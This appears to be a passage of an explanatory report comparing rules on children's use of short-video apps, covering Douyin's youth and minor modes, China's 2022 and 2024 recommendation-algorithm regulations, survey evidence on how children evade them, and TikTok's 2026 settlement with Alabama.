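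The European Parliament and the member states must approve the KIDS Act before it becomes law, and they could tighten the rule, for example by requiring that a clear request to see less of a theme always outweigh predicted watch time. Regulators could test this from outside the company by using test accounts to make the request and then keep watching videos on that theme.

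## Limits for minors in China and Alabama

The proposed KIDS Act would allow 13- and 14-year-olds an hour a day on social media, more than the 40 minutes Douyin set for children in China in 2021. In September 2026 TikTok agreed to a two-hour limit for teenagers in Alabama. Other rules determine what children see within these time limits.

### Douyin's youth mode

Douyin has offered optional time limits since 2018. In September 2021 it made youth mode automatic for users under 14 who had registered with their real names, according to Sixth Tone's *Douyin, China’s TikTok, Limits Young Users to 40 Minutes a Day*. The mode limited them to 40 minutes a day, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. RADII's *TikTok Maker ByteDance Limits Screen Time for Young Users* reports that they could not leave the mode on their own. Kuaishou offered a mode with the same limits but did not make it compulsory.

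To apply the limits, Douyin had to identify users under 14. Feng reported that ByteDance required users to authenticate their identities and suggested that parents help their children do so. The app would therefore treat a child using a parent's account as an adult. The automatic limits also did not cover teenagers aged 14 to 17.

Youth mode came with selected videos, including science experiments, museum exhibitions and explanations of history, according to the BBC's *China: Children given daily time limit on Douyin*. This selection may affect a child's feed more than the time limit does. If it includes no videos about extreme dieting, the ranking model cannot recommend any, however long the child watches a fitness clip. The model could still fill the child's 40 minutes with very similar science experiments.

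The 40-minute figure comes from ByteDance's 2021 announcement. National rules have changed since then, and it is unclear whether Douyin still applies the same limits.

### The 2022 rules on recommendation

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and three other agencies issued rules for recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules apply to adults' feeds as well as children's. Article 8 forbids companies to set up models that violate the law or ethics, for example by "leading users to addiction or excessive consumption" (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022).

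Article 8 directly restricts what a company may optimise for, but it does not define addiction or mention watch time. Douyin may have changed its value weights to comply, but outsiders can't check because it keeps the weights secret.

Several other articles affect the feed:

- Companies may not record illegal or harmful keywords as a user's interests and recommend content on that basis (Article 10).
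- The agencies encourage companies to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar content (Article 12). TikTok's dispersion tool has the same purpose.
- Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendation, and to choose or delete the tags that describe their interests (Article 17).
- Companies may not push content that could harm minors' health or lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, and may not use recommendations to lead them into online addiction (Article 18).

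The right to switch off personalisation took effect about 17 months before TikTok offered the same option in Europe. Large Chinese internet companies had begun to adapt before the rules came into force, according to a Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Deleting a tag may do less than a user expects. If she deletes "pranks", her embedding may still reflect months of watching pranks, and Article 17 does not mention embeddings.

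Article 24 requires services that can influence public opinion to file details of their algorithms with the regulator within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm and the company's assessment of it. Companies must also report changes to this information within ten working days. Douyin puts a new version of its shortlisting model into service every 5 to 10 minutes, which would amount to 2,000 to 4,000 versions in those two weeks. The filing covers the general design, so it gives the regulator little information about what the model has learned since.

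Regulators first warn a company that breaks Article 8, 17 or 24 and set a deadline to correct the problem, unless another law prescribes a different penalty. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). They can also suspend updates to the service's content, which would cost a video app far more than the fine.

The regulator's later campaign against the misuse of algorithms pushed Douyin to disclose more. The campaign's effect on the feed is harder to establish because Douyin did not publish a comparison of feeds before and after it.

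### From youth mode to minor mode

China's first comprehensive regulation on protecting minors online took effect on 1 January 2024. Online services must promptly change content, functions or rules that could make minors addicted, provide a "minor mode", and publish a yearly report on their anti-addiction work, according to an official briefing republished by the Zhengzhou Municipal Government. A ranking formula could count as a function or a rule, so the duty to change addictive features could extend to its value weights. The briefing gives companies no method for deciding whether a formula is addictive.

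The regulator had already published a draft design for minor mode in August 2023. In a law-journal article, Craven (2024) argued that the draft significantly burdened children and companies but did not depart radically from China's earlier restrictions or those of its East Asian neighbours.

The final guidelines followed in November 2024. Jiang (2024) reported in *Regulator issues guideline to create a safer online world for minors* that they link phones, apps and app stores, let users set an overall daily limit, and recommend content by age. For example, children under three should get audio to reduce their screen time, while content for those aged three to eight should encourage early learning and interests. The regulator called the guidelines a guidance document in a question-and-answer article published by Xinhua (2024). They therefore have less legal force than the 2024 regulation.

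In 2025 several phone makers and platforms connected their systems so that a parent could turn on minor mode on a phone and its apps with one tap, according to Fang, Wu and Yang (2026) of Beijing Normal University. When a parent turns the mode off on the phone, it also turns off in the apps. In January 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued a classification of online content that may harm minors, which also addresses the risk that recommendation algorithms and generative AI will spread such content. In February two government bodies called for improving minor mode with sensible time limits and more age-appropriate content.

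### Use, evasion and effects

Fang and colleagues used a 2025 survey to find out how many minors use the mode. The survey covers apps in general, so it does not show how many use Douyin's version.

| How often minors use minor mode | Share |
|---|---|
| Always | 9.7% |
| Often | 14.2% |
| Sometimes | 12.8% |
| Occasionally | 14.9% |
| Never, or don't know | 48.3% |

Only 27% of parents said they often turned it on for their children. Fang and colleagues found that most platforms still relied on self-reported ages or phone numbers to identify minors. Children could get around the mode by browsing as a guest, opening a second account or borrowing a device.

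Because few minors use the mode regularly, even a strict limit does much less to reduce average viewing. Suppose all minors watch short videos for 100 minutes a day, and the mode cuts this to 40 minutes for the 23.9% who use it always or often. If nobody else changes their habits, average viewing falls by 14%, to about 86 minutes. The drop is smaller if some children keep watching on a parent's phone.

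Some children may avoid the mode because it is dull. Fang and colleagues found that it mainly offers popular science and lessons, while minors mostly go online for entertainment and contact with friends. The mode also tends to block social features and video creation.

In the same survey, 86% of minors said they spent no more than three hours a day online. Fang and colleagues count this in favour of time limits, but almost half of the minors had never used the mode or did not know about it, and the figure is not compared with earlier use. They also cite Tencent's report that minors accounted for only 0.2% of playing time in its Chinese games in 2024, a record low. This is probably an underestimate, since a child playing on an adult's account would be counted as an adult.

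China's gaming limits are stricter than the rules for video apps, but children still evade them. In the survey, 54.7% of minors said the gaming system had clearly reduced their playing time or made them more careful with money, while 22% said they had many ways around it. So 29% of those who gave one of these two answers considered the limits ineffective. Wang, whose study treats the gaming limits as a natural experiment, also names borrowed adult IDs as a loophole.

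Wang's study uses the sharp age cutoff in the rules, and researchers could do the same for Douyin by comparing children just under 14 with those just over it. Account data alone would be misleading, because a 13-year-old who used her own account for 40 minutes and her father's for another hour would appear to have cut her viewing to 40 minutes. A survey of the whole household, or a record of use on each device, would give a better estimate.

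The legal scholar Liu Xiaochun (2025) attributes the mode's weaknesses to companies often lacking the information they need to identify minors, set their permissions and give parents control. Liu proposes using AI to adapt the protection to each child. Fang and colleagues also want AI to personalise recommendations in minor mode, and to lead children gradually from entertainment to science, culture and creative work. That would change the recommender's objective from only responding to a child's interests to also developing them, and would give the company more influence over what those interests become.

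### Does China give its children a safer TikTok?

The 2021 rules partly support a claim critics of TikTok often make, that ByteDance gives Chinese children a safe, educational app while offering an addictive one abroad. A 12-year-old registered on Douyin under her own name had a fixed time limit, a night closure and selected videos, and could not turn them off. ByteDance acknowledged the stricter treatment in its 2021 announcement: "Yes, we are more strict with teenagers." American teenagers later got only a 60-minute prompt on TikTok, which barely reduced their use.

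But this comparison is between a protected account in China and an ordinary teenage account in America. TikTok also restricted content and interactions for American users under 13. Many Chinese minors don't use the protected mode, and Douyin's ordinary feed follows a ranking formula much like TikTok's. In the 2025 survey, 41.7% of the minors asked about apps' recommendations called them varied and either helpful or relaxing. Another 19.7% said they lacked variety and made it easy to keep watching the same kind of thing.

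The difference is also weak evidence of ByteDance's intentions. Chinese authorities had pressed companies for years to limit children's use, so Douyin had a strong reason to act at home that TikTok did not have abroad. The rules also serve political aims: the 2022 provisions require companies to promote "mainstream value orientations" and restrict which organisations' news they may distribute. A child may therefore see fewer harmful videos and have less access to information that the government dislikes.

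The claim is accurate for children whom Douyin identifies as under 14, at least under the 2021 rules. It is a much less accurate description of what most Chinese teenagers watch.

### The Alabama settlement

Alabama sued TikTok in 2025, arguing that its highly personalised algorithm was addictive and that the company knew it harmed children. They settled on 25 September 2026, three days before the trial was due to start. Alabama would have been the first state to put its claims against TikTok to a jury, according to Associated Press' *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (2026).

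TikTok agreed to offer teenagers in Alabama a feed without personalisation. It will also limit them to two hours a day, close the app to them from midnight to 6 a.m., and interrupt them with "productive pauses" after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling and again at the 60- and 90-minute marks. Other terms include stronger age checks, parental controls and moderation, private accounts by default, and a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic procedures.

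Meta had accepted similar terms a month earlier in a settlement with most states, including Alabama. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the pause at 15 minutes in that agreement is a notice, and the pauses at 60 and 90 minutes fill the screen. Some of the wording in TikTok's settlement is identical to Meta's, but the internet-law scholar Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, considers TikTok's product commitments weak compared with Meta's.

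TikTok will pay Alabama $100 million for restitution and remediation, which will probably fund youth mental health services and other programmes. Keller puts the total initial payment at $116.2 million. Alabama will get another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general reach similar agreements in time. Novak Jones (2026) puts the threshold at 40 in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*. The total would then be $300 million by Keller's figures, which matches the maximum the attorney general's office gave in CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns*.

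Keller objects that this arrangement gives a state a financial interest in the spread of one company's terms. She also argues that such settlements let officials obtain restrictions that would violate the First Amendment if a law imposed them, and give the public and young users no chance to challenge them. Supporters could reply that Congress has not acted and that a settlement protects teenagers sooner than years of litigation would.

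### What each measure changes

In this table, "data" means the information about a user that the recommender can use to choose her videos.

| Place | Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Douyin | 40-minute limit and night closure | Time |
| Douyin | Selected videos | Candidate videos |
| China, 2022 | Ban on addictive models | Objective, if enforced |
| China, 2022 | Ban on harmful interest tags | Data |
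| China, 2022 | Breaking up similar content | Candidate videos, after scoring |
| China, 2022 | Option to switch off personalisation or delete tags | Data |
| China, 2022 | Ban on pushing harmful content to minors | Candidate videos |
| China, 2022 | Filing of algorithms | Nothing directly |
| China, 2024 | Duty to change addictive content, functions or rules | Potentially all four |
| China, 2024 | Minor-mode guidelines | Time and candidate videos |
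| Alabama | Optional feed without personalisation | Data |
| Alabama | Two-hour limit, night closure and pauses | Time |
| Alabama | Stronger moderation | Candidate videos |
| Alabama | Payments | Nothing in the feed |

Time limits can protect sleep and reduce the total number of harmful videos a child sees, but they allow enough time for a feed to become repetitive. The Wall Street Journal's test account kentucky_96 had its feed narrow within 36 minutes, less than Douyin's daily limit, and some of Amnesty International's accounts got repetitive feeds with less than an hour of use a day. A pause after 15 minutes interrupts a run of similar videos, but the same ranking model selects the next video.

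Alabama's limit also mainly affects heavy users. According to figures in Kentucky's complaint, the average teenager on TikTok already used it for less than two hours a day. A teenager who watches for four hours would lose half that time but could move to another app. Meta's settlement allows two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, so a teenager in Alabama could spend four hours a day on the three apps without exceeding either limit.

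A firm limit could slightly change which models TikTok launches. Once a teenager has used her two hours, a more engaging model cannot increase her time on the app that day. It can still bring her back on more days, which ByteDance also counts as success.

The feed without personalisation is Alabama's most direct response to the algorithm its lawsuit blamed, but teenagers have to choose it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute made a similar criticism of Meta's settlement, which leaves the algorithmic feed largely untouched and only requires reminders that teenagers can choose a chronological one. According to the institute, such a feed has been available in the European Union for years, with no measurable evidence that young people are more satisfied or better off. This may be because few choose it, or because an unpersonalised feed can also be repetitive or full of spam.

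For a teenager who does choose it, TikTok's update speed would matter less. Minute-level updates could bring newly popular videos into her feed sooner, but lingering on a sad video would no longer fill her feed with more sad videos.
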